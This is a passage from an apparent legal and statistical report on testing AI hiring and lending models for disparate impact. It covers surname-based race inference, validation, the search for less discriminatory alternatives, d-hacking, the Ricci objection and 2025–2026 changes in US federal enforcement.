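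If the model reacts to other text that differs by race among people with the same surname, weighting finds only 7 points of the 20-point gap. The true impact ratio is 0.71, but the weighted ratio is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. BIRDiE estimates this gap correctly, but its estimate for the model that reacts to surnames is nearly three times the true gap. If group B applicants scored higher on their text than group A applicants with the same surname, weighting would instead make group B's position look worse than it was.

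A name-swap test can show which model the employer has, but the log can't, because it contains only the pass rates for X and Y. If swapping the names has no effect, the difference in pass rates between X and Y must come from elsewhere in the applications.

A model may react to both the surname and the rest of the text, and the two effects can work against each other. Suppose the text lowers B applicants' pass rate by 20 points, as before, but the surname X raises the pass rate by 8 points for everyone who has it. The true gap is 15.2 points. The pass rates for X and Y are 62% and 66%, so weighting gives a gap of 2.4 points and BIRDiE gives 6.7. An employer that relied on either estimate would greatly underestimate the gap. If a name-swap test measures the 8-point effect, the analyst can recover the true gap by subtracting 8 points from X's pass rate, estimating the gap due to the text, and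 then adding the name's effect back for each group. This works only if the name has the same effect on everyone and the text lowers B applicants' pass rate by the same amount under either surname.

Weighting is nearly useless when the proxies are weak and the model reacts to text other than the name. In this two-surname example, weighting multiplies the true gap by (2p − 1)², where p is group B's share of the people named X. With p at 0.8, it retains 36% of the gap. With p at 0.6, which is closer to what an uninformative first name might provide, it retains 4%, so a 20-point gap appears as 0.8 points. BIRDiE corrects for this shrinkage but also magnifies random error. Finding almost no racial difference in a set of chat logs may therefore be weak evidence that the chatbot treats the groups alike.

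Unlike a name-swap test, proxy inference leaves names unchanged and uses them to estimate the race of real people, so the model doesn't need to recognise the names or even see them. An employer that removes names before screening but keeps them on file can still estimate selection rates by race. The estimate could also pick up the effect of a rule against career gaps, which a name-swap test misses, though the effect would probably look smaller than it is. Proxy inference also doesn't require distinctive names. It can include everyone whose name appears in the census tables, although common names provide less information.

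### Consent, privacy and other countries

Few job applicants or chatbot users have agreed to let anyone estimate their race. LinkedIn lets members opt out but does not ask their permission first. The estimates can also do harm if they reach the people or systems that make decisions about individuals, and Chalavadi and colleagues say their own model should not inform such decisions. Keeping only group totals, as LinkedIn does, reduces that risk.

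Asking people their race is better than inferring it, where the law allows. Xin and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could hold data on race and run the tests, so that the company never sees anyone's answer. Even a small sample of voluntary answers would help an employer check whether BISG works for its applicants, although the people who answer may differ from those who don't. This check is especially important for employers that hire young people, because researchers have found BISG less accurate for younger age groups.

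The method is also hard to use outside the United States. The census surname table covers only names shared by at least 100 people and a few broad racial categories, so it can't separate people of Korean origin from those of Chinese origin, and most countries publish no comparable table. Chasalow and colleagues replace the table with short lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. These lists are misleading on their own. For example, one list of Asian surnames included Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The researchers therefore group similar names and compare where people with those names live to where each ethnic or religious group lives. If a set of names is common wherever a group is common and rare elsewhere, members of that group probably use those names often.

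On Lebanon's voter registry, which records each person's religious sect, the resulting probabilities were accurate enough to estimate group disparities. The method works best with figures on where each group lives, which many countries don't publish in detail. Without these figures, it depends much more on the quality of the lists.

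## Job-relatedness and the search for less discriminatory alternatives

A gap in selection rates, whether measured from recorded race or estimated from surnames, establishes only the first step of a disparate impact claim. The employer can still justify its model, and the plaintiff can then propose a less discriminatory alternative. Both arguments depend on how well the model predicts an outcome the business may legitimately consider, such as job performance for an employer or repayment for a lender. Name-swap tests and comparisons of selection rates do not measure this predictive accuracy.

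### Three kinds of validation

Psychologists who study hiring call the process of checking this "validation", and the Uniform Guidelines of 1978 accept three kinds.

Criterion validation compares scores with a measure of success, called the criterion. An employer might have a model score 200 applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and a year later compare the new employees' scores with their output. It could instead score the old applications of its current staff, which is quicker but leaves out everyone it rejected. The guidelines generally treat a procedure as related to the criterion if the correlation between its scores and the criterion is statistically significant at the 5% level.

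Content validation shows that a procedure samples the job itself, as a typing test does for typists. A coding exercise that resembles the daily work may qualify, but if a language model grades it, someone also has to check that the model's grades match an expert's. The guidelines don't allow content validation for mental traits, so it can't be used to justify a model that infers "leadership" or "good judgment" from a résumé.

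Construct validation is for traits such as "cultural fit". The employer must show that the procedure measures the trait and that people with more of it do the job better. An employer whose model scores a candidate 7 out of 10 for cultural fit would need evidence of both, and few employers could define the trait, let alone measure it independently.

Validation applies to a particular model, prompt and cut-off. GPT-4o-mini advanced far fewer candidates than GPT-3.5 on the same hiring task, so evidence from the older model would be of little use in validating the newer one. The Office of Legal Counsel would require much less of employers at this step, but even under its interpretation, a plaintiff who proposes an "equally effective" alternative needs some way to measure effectiveness.

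The main difficulty is that nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose scores correlate with performance at 0.20 among the people an employer hired, and scores vary twice as much among all applicants as among those hired. The standard correction is

0.20 × 2 / √[1 + 0.20² × (2² − 1)] ≈ 0.38

The corrected figure is nearly twice as high, but it assumes that the same straight-line relationship holds among the people the employer turned away. Lenders have the same problem. The law firm Relman Colfax, in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), noted that the lending platform Upstart could train its model only on loans it had approved and borrowers had accepted. If an earlier version of the model wrongly rejected good borrowers, the data did not show the mistake, and any alternative trained on the same data would have the same gap.

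An overall accuracy figure can also hide poor performance for one group. A model with 71% accuracy might be right about 80% of group A and 62% of group B. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue in *Modernizing Fair Lending* that lenders and regulators have overlooked such differences in how well a model identifies creditworthy people because they usually focus on approval rates. An employer should therefore report validation results for each group with enough data.

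### Past decisions as a yardstick

Many employers have no usable performance data and may instead check whether a model agrees with their recruiters. Agreement is reassuring only if the recruiters choose well. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) offers a careful way to make this comparison. It builds test cases from real profiles on a European marketplace for freelancers, varies every combination of the criteria, and estimates how much weight a language model gives to each criterion. An employer can then compare those weights with its recruiters' preferences.

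Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom would do the job well. Past recruiters hired all 50 good applicants from group A but only 30 of the 50 from group B. One model copies the recruiters' decisions exactly, and another picks everyone who would do well.

| | Copies the recruiters | Picks the good workers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with past decisions | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy on actual performance | 90% | 100% |
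| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 1.0 |

An employer that measured accuracy against biased past decisions would reject the better model as less accurate, and would appear to have proved that the disparity was necessary. Supervisors' ratings can introduce the same bias into a criterion study. Counts of errors or completed deliveries are less prone to it, but they can also depend on who gets the easier assignments.

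### How effective an alternative has to be

A less discriminatory alternative serves the same purpose as the challenged practice with less disparate impact. The law is vague about how well it must serve that purpose. In 1989 the Supreme Court required alternatives to be "equally effective". Congress responded in 1991 by restoring the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that ruling, but Black and colleagues point out that the earlier law was also unclear. Courts have since asked for alternatives that are "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC suggested in 2023 that "comparably effective" was enough. The federal housing department rejected the "equally effective" standard for housing cases in 2013.

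The law is also unclear about cost. An early appeals court decision held that avoiding some administrative expense could not justify an otherwise unlawful practice, but courts have sometimes rejected alternatives because they cost too much. In cases against the car-finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB listed three alternatives to the companies' pricing policies, and each alternative would have reduced interest revenue.

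### Model multiplicity and the duty to search

Black and colleagues use a strict standard in their own argument: a less discriminatory alternative must be as accurate as the original model. They argue that such alternatives almost always exist because of model multiplicity, which means that many models can be equally accurate overall while making different predictions about individuals.

Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a loan, and five of each would repay. One model wrongly approves two men and wrongly rejects two women, so it approves seven men and three women, for an impact ratio of 0.43. A second model wrongly approves one applicant and wrongly rejects one in each group, so it approves five men and five women, for a ratio of 1.0. Both models make four mistakes in 20 decisions, so both are 80% accurate. The first model's disparity comes entirely from wrongly approving only men and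 wrongly rejecting only women.

Developers already train and compare many models to find the most accurate. Black and colleagues argue that comparing disparities at the same time adds little work, whereas a plaintiff usually has neither the data nor the means to build an alternative model. They also think it makes little sense to call a model "necessary" when a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate, less discriminatory one. They conclude that an employer or lender should have to show at the second step that it made such a search before adopting its model. The plaintiff could still propose an overlooked alternative at the third step.

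One objection to putting this burden on the defendant is that nobody can prove that no alternative exists. The housing department gave that reason in 2013 for leaving the burden with plaintiffs. The proposal by Black and colleagues avoids the problem by requiring the defendant to prove only that it searched reasonably. Whether a search was reasonable would depend on the defendant's resources, what its competitors do and the size of the disparity. This standard is workable, but it gives the judge a lot of discretion.

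Black and colleagues accept that multiplicity has limits, since a highly accurate model makes few mistakes to redistribute. They also note that a less discriminatory alternative can sometimes come from changing what the model predicts. When researchers working with US tax data changed the target from whether a taxpayer had committed fraud to how much money an audit would recover, the disparate impact fell, and they didn't need to collect new data.

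### What the formal results rule out

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examined how far a search for less discriminatory alternatives can go. The first version, titled *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, presented the results as limits. The later version still proves limits on the search but describes them as weak.

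Laufer and colleagues begin with the problem of defining an alternative. If no two applicants are identical, someone can always write a rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no disparity on another by memorising the right answer for each person. Such a rule would be useless for new applicants. Developers normally detect memorisation by testing on data they kept aside, but by the time a case reaches court, the plaintiff may have seen all the data. They therefore define an alternative as a model that one can reasonably project to be at least as accurate and significantly less discriminatory on future applicants. A judge would have to consider, for example, whether the proposed model was far more complex than the original and so more likely to have memorised its data.

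Their next result concerns the supposed trade-off between accuracy and equality. They measure a model's usefulness to the firm as

U = true positive rate − λ × false positive rate

where λ is the weight the firm gives to wrongly selecting someone. If group 1 has the higher share of people who would succeed, a rule with equal selection rates and at least the same usefulness exists exactly when the current model's U is no higher than

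U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not succeed, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares who would succeed in each group. If each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 in group 1 and 40 in group 2 would succeed, and λ is 1, then the threshold is 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which here corresponds to 90% accuracy. An employer whose model is 71% accurate is far below that and can't claim that the disparity is mathematically unavoidable.

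The theorem assumes that the firm knows everyone's true outcome and may make some decisions at random. Real models are built without that knowledge, so the theorem refutes one defence but does not show that anyone could build the better model.

The remaining theorem is that deciding whether any less discriminatory rule exists is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the problem grows. But Laufer and colleagues also give an efficient method for getting arbitrarily close to the least discriminatory rule, again assuming full information about the population. If the law required an alternative to improve on the original by some minimum amount, a firm could search well enough to be legally safe without finding the least discriminatory rule.

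They also tried a simple search on real data, retraining the same type of model 100 times on random resamples of its training data and keeping the one with the lowest disparity on a separate evaluation set. On census income data, this reduced disparity on fresh data for all three types of model they tried. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, disparity fell by about one percentage point and usefulness rose slightly. With logistic regression, a common statistical model, disparity fell by 1.7 points, and usefulness fell by a small but significant amount. On a much smaller German credit dataset that had little disparity to begin with, the search produced no reliable improvement.

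The resampling search for random forests picked the model that was least discriminatory on fresh data only 37% of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often discard a model that later proves less discriminatory. Black and colleagues suggest that a plaintiff could use a rejected model as evidence that the firm knew of an alternative. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for having rejected such models, since a firm that never searched would have none to explain. Their warning is persuasive where the two models looked alike at the time, but not where the firm's own records showed a clear difference.

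### An exhaustive search

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, replace trial and error with an exact search over linear models, which multiply each fact about an applicant by a weight, add up the results and approve anyone above a threshold. Their program looks for the weights that minimise the disparity without rejecting more applicants who would repay, or approving more who would default, than the old model did. These conditions protect the lender better than requiring equal accuracy would, because an equally accurate model can make mistakes that cost the lender more money.

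The solver divides the possible weights into regions and discards any region that cannot contain a better answer. It keeps track of the best model found so far and a lower bound on the disparity that any linear model could achieve. When that model's disparity equals the bound, no linear model does better on that data. The method can therefore find a less discriminatory alternative or prove that none exists among linear models.

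Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three public datasets and found a less discriminatory model in every one. The improvement held on fresh data in 15 of them, and in 14 the solver proved that it had found the best possible linear model. In the clearest example, the researchers trained a logistic regression model on public credit data to stand in for a lender's. The rate at which it wrongly rejected creditworthy applicants differed by 13.9 percentage points between those with thin credit files and the rest, and the search reduced this gap to 3.3 points. This result doesn't show how much the method would reduce a racial gap in approvals, because it measures errors and groups applicants by credit history.

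### The Upstart monitorship

The best-documented search on a working commercial model took place at Upstart, whose software approves and prices loans for banks using data that include borrowers' education. In 2020 a consumer group argued that using education data would disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart, the consumer group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, and Upstart gave the monitor access to the model and data.

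The monitor reviewing Upstart's model found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of White applicants'. Under the monitor's method, this triggered a search for less discriminatory alternatives. The monitor tried many combinations of the model's inputs and training settings, and measured accuracy and disparity each time. It would not recommend a model that created a new disparity for another protected group. By 2022 it had found an alternative it considered viable, but the alternative was obsolete because Upstart had already updated its model.

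Relman Colfax's final *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes a disagreement between the monitor and Upstart over how to decide whether an alternative model is accurate enough. The monitor estimated the range within which the existing model was likely to perform, and accepted any alternative whose performance fell inside it. Upstart compared the two models directly and wanted to reject any alternative that was measurably less accurate, however small the difference. It argued that banks and investors supply its capital because its predictions are accurate, so it can't accept a loss of accuracy that an ordinary bank might tolerate.

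Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that if alternatives had to be equally accurate, lenders would "rarely if ever" adopt them. A developer tunes the existing model to score as high as possible on one measure, so almost any other model will score a little lower. Relman Colfax also suggested looking at how a company treats similar drops in performance in other situations. Some lenders keep using a model until its performance has dropped by 5%, and a lender that does so would struggle to explain why a 3% drop is unacceptable when it reduces discrimination.

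Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 90% trigger. It also proposed its own method of reducing disparities, but the monitor did not validate the company's claims for it, according to a joint statement published by Upstart. The parties improved the testing procedure over years of cooperation but never agreed on when Upstart would have to adopt an alternative.

### The candidates for a language model

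An employer that uses a language model can change the configuration around the model, and most of these changes take minutes, though the employer usually can't retrain the model 100 times.

- **The base model.** Models differ widely in how they treat the same applicants, so switching is an obvious thing to try.
- **The prompt and the job advertisement.** In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, advertisements that stressed assertive, competitive qualities lowered models' scores for women, and language about cooperation partly reversed the effect.
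- **The rubric.** Instead of asking for an overall rating, the employer can ask for scores on separate criteria and drop any that don't predict performance. If career gaps don't, removing them from the rubric could reduce the disparity at no cost in accuracy.
- **Redaction.** Removing names and pronouns barely changed the impact ratios in Gaebler and colleagues' teaching applications, so an employer shouldn't expect much from it alone.
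- **The cut-off.** A lower one often raises the impact ratio, but the employer then has to interview more people.
- **Fine-tuning.** The employer trains the model further on its own data. Training on past hiring decisions would teach the model to copy the recruiters, so performance data are much better.

Changing the base model may help less than one would expect from the number of models on the market, because models from different vendors can share a bias, and switching between them won't remove it. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and found that their demographic biases were more alike afterwards. When models rated one applicant at a time, the rate of systemic exclusion, in which the same applicants lose out across models, rose from 0.4–0.9% before post-training to 47–55% afterwards, depending on the applicant's age.

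Switching models to help one group can hurt another. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 29 models and found that they generally favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, and that alignment training strengthened both tendencies. An employer that searched only for a better racial impact ratio could choose a model that is worse for disabled applicants. An employer that applied the Upstart monitor's rule against creating new disparities for other groups would catch this if it also tested for disability.

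Some of what looks like bias may be general instability. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models used to rank résumés could be as sensitive to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes in race or gender. For such a model, averaging scores across several versions of the prompt might improve both accuracy and fairness, and would be one of the first alternatives to try.

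The exact search that Gillis and colleagues devised does not work on free-form prompts, because nobody can list every possible prompt. It could work on a rubric. If the language model scores each application on ten criteria and a fixed formula combines the scores, the search can cover all possible weights in that formula. The employer would then know whether any other weighting of the same scores does better on its data, though a different rubric might do better than any of them.

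Few published studies from 2025 or 2026 run a complete search for less discriminatory alternatives on a language model. Most audit models as they are, or measure how a single modification changes the gap between groups. The job candidates are often invented, so researchers have no record of who would have done the job well and can't tell whether a fairer configuration is equally effective. Employers with performance records could run such a search now, but they have little reason to publish the results.

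### Choosing between three configurations

Suppose an employer has 1,000 past applicants whose later performance it knows, and tests three configurations on them:

| Configuration | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A, in use now | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| B, new rubric | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| C, new rubric and different base model | 0.69 | 0.91 |

B seems the obvious choice because it is as accurate as A and clears the four-fifths threshold. Whether C also qualifies depends on the question on which Upstart and its monitor disagreed. With 1,000 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for A's accuracy runs from about 0.68 to 0.74. C's accuracy falls inside that interval, so a simplified version of the monitor's rule would accept C. Suppose, however, that A and C disagree about 60 applicants, and that A is right about 40 of them and C about 20. Comparing the two models directly then gives an accuracy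 loss of 2 percentage points, with an interval of 0.5 to 3.5, so Upstart's approach would reject C.

Both rules depend too much on the size of the test. With only 100 applicants, A's interval would run from 0.62 to 0.80, so the monitor's rule would accept much worse models. In a very large test, a direct comparison would reject an alternative over a difference too small to notice at work. A better method is to decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy matters, as in an equivalence test, and to justify that margin by the employer's other choices. If the employer recently moved to a cheaper model that was 2 points less accurate, it has little basis for rejecting C over the same loss.

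The employer then tests B on fresh applicants, and its impact ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.78, although B itself has not changed. The employer had picked B partly for its high ratio, and a high ratio in one sample is partly luck. Suppose the employer tried 12 versions of the new rubric, each with a true ratio of 0.78, and sampling error typically moved each result up or down by 0.03, independently of the others. The best of the 12 would show a ratio of about 0.83 on average, and this overestimate would grow if the employer tried more versions.

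B probably still improves on A. The employer didn't choose A for its result in this test, so A's ratio of 0.74 doesn't have the same upward bias. But B's likely gain in the ratio is about 0.04 instead of 0.09, and B no longer passes the four-fifths rule. C's ratio of 0.91 needs the same check before anyone relies on it.

### D-hacking

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) named this problem after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only the one that gives a significant result. A firm can d-hack by accident, or deliberately to make a discriminatory model look fair.

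They demonstrated it on Boston mortgage data by training four types of model to reduce the gap in approvals between men and women. They repeated this on ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20.1 percentage points, about twice that of the others. But on one division its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of any model on that division. By reporting only that result, a lender could have made logistic regression look like the fairest model even though it was the most discriminatory on average.

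Fresh data from the same source don't solve the problem if the applicants change. Black, Gillis and Hall also trained models on mortgage applications from the county that includes Boston and tested them in a nearby, more rural area. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 points to 30.6. An employer that tunes a prompt on applicants for office jobs in one city should expect similar changes in the gap when it uses the prompt elsewhere.

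Courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity isn't due to chance. Black, Gillis and Hall argue that a firm that claims its model is fair should meet the same standard. They recommend repeating fairness tests on several divisions of the data, reporting confidence intervals, recording every analysis and registering the test plan in advance. A regulator could also test models on a secret hypothetical population, though it would have to change the population regularly so that developers couldn't tune their models to it.

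These precautions matter even more for language models, because anyone can try 50 prompts in an afternoon. The simplest protection is to divide past applicants into two sets, search for better prompts on one for as long as necessary, and use the other only once, for the final choice. The log should include the failed prompts so that readers know how many were tried.

### The objection from *Ricci*

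The legal objection is that an employer that chooses B over A because of B's impact ratio is making a decision based on race. It comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white firefighters had done better than the others, and threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a claim.

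The Office of Legal Counsel takes the principle further and views even a race-neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because it disadvantages members of the group whose share falls. If the employer interviews the same number of people under B as under A, some group A applicants who would have passed under A will fail under B. On this view, they could complain that they lost an interview because of race.

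Black and colleagues reply to a related objection, based on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against affirmative action in college admissions. They argue that the Court condemned using race to make decisions about individuals, and that a developer who compares the overall results of two models makes no such decision. They add that the ruling rested on a constitutional clause that doesn't directly bind private employers. This second argument doesn't apply to *Ricci*, which interpreted Title VII, but the distinction between making decisions about individuals and choosing an overall design is relevant to both cases.

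The Court gave a more direct reply in *Ricci* itself, saying that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers everyone a fair opportunity. New Haven had discarded the results of an exam that firefighters had studied for under announced rules. An employer that compares configurations on past applications and chooses one before the next vacancy opens does not take away anyone's results.

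The structure of Title VII also supports the search for less discriminatory alternatives. At the third step, an employer is liable if it refuses an alternative that has less disparate impact, and it can't identify that alternative without comparing outcomes by race. The Office of Legal Counsel keeps this step. If choosing an equally effective practice because it reduces a disparity were always unlawful, an employer could break the law whether it accepted or refused the alternative.

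These replies are strongest when the employer searches for alternatives before it has any applicants and then treats everyone alike. They are weaker if it runs the model on applicants, dislikes the racial make-up of the shortlist and switches to another prompt, which is close to what New Haven did. Either way, employers may not adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, which Congress prohibited in 1991.

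Other methods fall in between. Upstart adjusted its data so that colleges where one racial group made up at least 80% of students had the same average graduate income as other colleges. The adjustment applied to a college's graduates of every race, but Upstart used race to decide which colleges to adjust. Fine-tuning a model on racial labels until selection rates are equal is riskier still, and Black and colleagues concede that such training may raise legal concerns that comparing finished models does not.

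## Evidence before United States federal agencies and courts

Since 2025, federal agencies have largely stopped acting on evidence that a hiring model has a disparate impact. But Congress hasn't changed Title VII, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it, so test results that an agency would not act on may be enough for a lawsuit to proceed.

### The federal retreat

President Trump began the federal government's retreat from disparate impact liability in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the order's aim of eliminating such liability "to the maximum degree possible". The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the order directed agencies to stop enforcing it and that the EEOC has done so.

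In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money, such as school districts. The department argues, and the Office of Legal Counsel repeats, that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that Congress added disparate impact to Title VII but never to Title VI. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs couldn't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. That left only the government to enforce the disparate impact regulations, so nobody can enforce them once an agency removes them. In March the Labor Department sent the White House a rule cutting back its own regulations for grant programmes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026).

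Effective 21 July 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation, which had stated that a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effects alone. The removal may matter more than the withdrawal of employment guidelines, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no counterpart to Title VII's three steps, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. Opponents sued over the rule in October 2026. The statute's wording weakens their case, but regulators had long relied on committee reports from the 1970s in which Congress endorsed the approach in *Griggs*. Even if the challengers win, the statute protects lenders that followed the regulation in good faith in the meantime.

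In employment, the main step was an Office of Legal Counsel opinion of 9 June 2026, which concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional. Lawyers disagree about which agencies it binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says only the EEOC, which requested it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says all federal agencies. At least one other agency has acted on it. OPM, which oversees federal hiring, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations at the end of July but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related and based on a sound job analysis. In October the EEOC withdrew its guidance on criminal background checks (SHRM, *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance*, 2026).

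The EEOC is withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines in two parts. According to the agency's agenda, which National Law Review set out in July, the part that tells employers how to validate a selection procedure was to be withdrawn in November 2026, effective January 2027. The EEOC sent the rescission to the White House for review in October. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described it as close, but no final rule had been reported by early December.

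The other part requires employers to keep records that can be used to compare selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity. The July agenda listed removing this part only as a proposal. DirectEmployers (2026) reported that on 24 June the White House renewed approval for this record-keeping until June 2029. For anyone testing a model, these records matter more than the advice on validation. If employers stop keeping them, plaintiffs will more often have to infer race from names and addresses. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to end the annual reports in which large employers break down their workforce by race and sex. Those reports cover employees but not applicants, so they cannot be used to calculate selection rates.

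Withdrawing the guidelines has a downside for employers, who lose an officially approved way to prove that a test is job-related. National Law Review points out that they will still need to prove this when a private plaintiff sues. Courts may continue to treat the old validation principles as persuasive.

### The three demands in the June 2026 opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, accepts that Title VII includes disparate impact but treats it as a way of detecting hidden intent. On this view, an employer should be liable only if the evidence suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Office derives three requirements from this view and considers all of them essential.

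The Office's reading makes the business-necessity defence easy to meet. An employer would have to show only that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability. For example, an employer whose model rejects people with career gaps could say that recent experience helps, without checking whether it does. The Office counts 34 items of documentation that the Uniform Guidelines call essential for criterion validation, 25 for construct validation and 19 for content validation, and it thinks Title VII does not require such elaborate documentation.

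The Office would presume that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job-related. This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which Duke Power lost over those same requirements. The Office replies that Duke Power's record of segregation created a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers even though the lower courts had found no such intent.

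The plaintiff must also show that a specific practice caused the disparity, and must allege facts to support this from the start of the case. Title VII already requires a particular practice, so the effect of the Office's position depends largely on what it means by "external factors", which it says don't count. A more sensible reading excludes only disparities that would exist without the practice. Suppose group B has more career gaps because its members more often care for relatives. The employer didn't cause the gaps, but its career-gap rule turns them into a difference in selection rates. If an outside cause of that kind defeated the claim, the workers in *Griggs* would have lost too, because Duke Power didn't cause the difference in high school graduation. A tester can check whether the rule caused the disparity by running the same applicants through the model without the rule and seeing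 whether the disparity disappears.

Finally, the plaintiff must produce particular evidence of an alternative that has less disparate impact and is equally effective, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's judgement prevails. That standard is very hard to meet with data. Suppose an employer's current model and an alternative are each right about 710 of 1,000 past applicants. They disagree about 60 applicants, and each is right about 30 of those. The measured difference in accuracy is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 1.5 percentage points. A larger test would narrow the interval but never to zero, so an employer could nearly always call the question debatable. A court would need to decide how large a loss of accuracy is small enough to ignore, and the Office proposes no such margin.

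The Office's opinion does not address disparate impact under the age discrimination law. The Office also says that statistics can still help prove intentional discrimination, for example in a case about an employer's "pattern or practice" of treating a group worse. It insists that Title VII protects majority and minority groups equally.

### The arguments for the opinion and the replies

The Office's main argument is that disparate impact liability pushes employers towards the discrimination that the law forbids. Nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so an employer that fears a lawsuit over any disparity has a reason to balance its workforce by race. The Office argues that the Constitution doesn't let the government pressure employers to do what it couldn't do itself.

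The Office cites two Supreme Court cases outside employment law for support. In 2015 the Court allowed disparate impact claims in housing, but warned that liability based on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. In 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, it held that a section of the Voting Rights Act creates liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, although Congress had written that section to cover discriminatory results. The Office thinks Title VII must be read similarly to survive a constitutional challenge.

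Former officials, including two former EEOC chairs, Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, in addition to intentional discrimination. They object that the Office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci* and ignores how the majority reconciled the two kinds of discrimination. They say *Callais* concerned deliberate racial redistricting and has little bearing on employment. They also say the Office offers no evidence that the law pressures employers into racial decisions.

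The former officials think the opinion would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the requirements of the job. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) argues more broadly that the Office's changes would make it easier to exclude capable workers, and that the changes disregard what Congress intended in 1991.

The critics have the better argument about the statute. The 1991 text sets out the three steps without mentioning intent, and Congress wrote it partly to make employers prove business necessity. A presumption that most requirements are job-related nearly removes that burden. But the Office's more fundamental claim is about the Constitution, which no statute can override, and *Callais* shows that the Supreme Court is willing to narrow an established civil rights law on similar grounds. Crowell & Moring expects employers to raise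 the Office's arguments in court.

Husch Blackwell notes that, for now, the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or bind federal judges. Labour economists and lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* say it doesn't mean employers can stop monitoring hiring tests.

### What a private plaintiff has to plead and prove

Someone who wants to sue under Title VII must first file a charge with the EEOC. If the agency declines to pursue it, the person can still go to court.

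A plaintiff needs much less evidence to start a case than to win one. The complaint has to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the judge assumes for the moment that those facts are true. Applicants rarely know who else applied or what scores a model gave, so they can seldom include selection rates in the complaint. If the judge lets the case proceed, they can demand the employer's records and, perhaps, access to the model. By trial, they need statistics that show a disparity and tie it to a particular practice.

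In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), where supervisors had chosen whom to promote at their own discretion, the Supreme Court held that disparate impact also covers subjective decisions. A model's overall rating of a résumé is much like those supervisors' decisions, so an employer can't avoid a disparate impact claim by saying that its model weighs the whole application and follows no fixed rule.

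### Testers and experts in court

Under *Havens*, a tester who receives false information about housing can sue. The law is less settled for employment. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed two Black testers to sue under Title VII although neither wanted the job, but other appeals courts don't have to follow that decision. Organisations that send testers have faced a further obstacle since 2024, when the Supreme Court, in a case about an abortion drug, called *Havens* an unusual case and held that an organisation can't create a right to sue by spending money to investigate something it opposes.

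A name-swap test of a language model has no human tester. The applicants are invented, and the researcher who submits their résumés hasn't been denied a job or lied to about a vacancy. Such a test is therefore unlikely to support a lawsuit by itself. It is better suited to a case brought by a real applicant, where an expert witness can present it.

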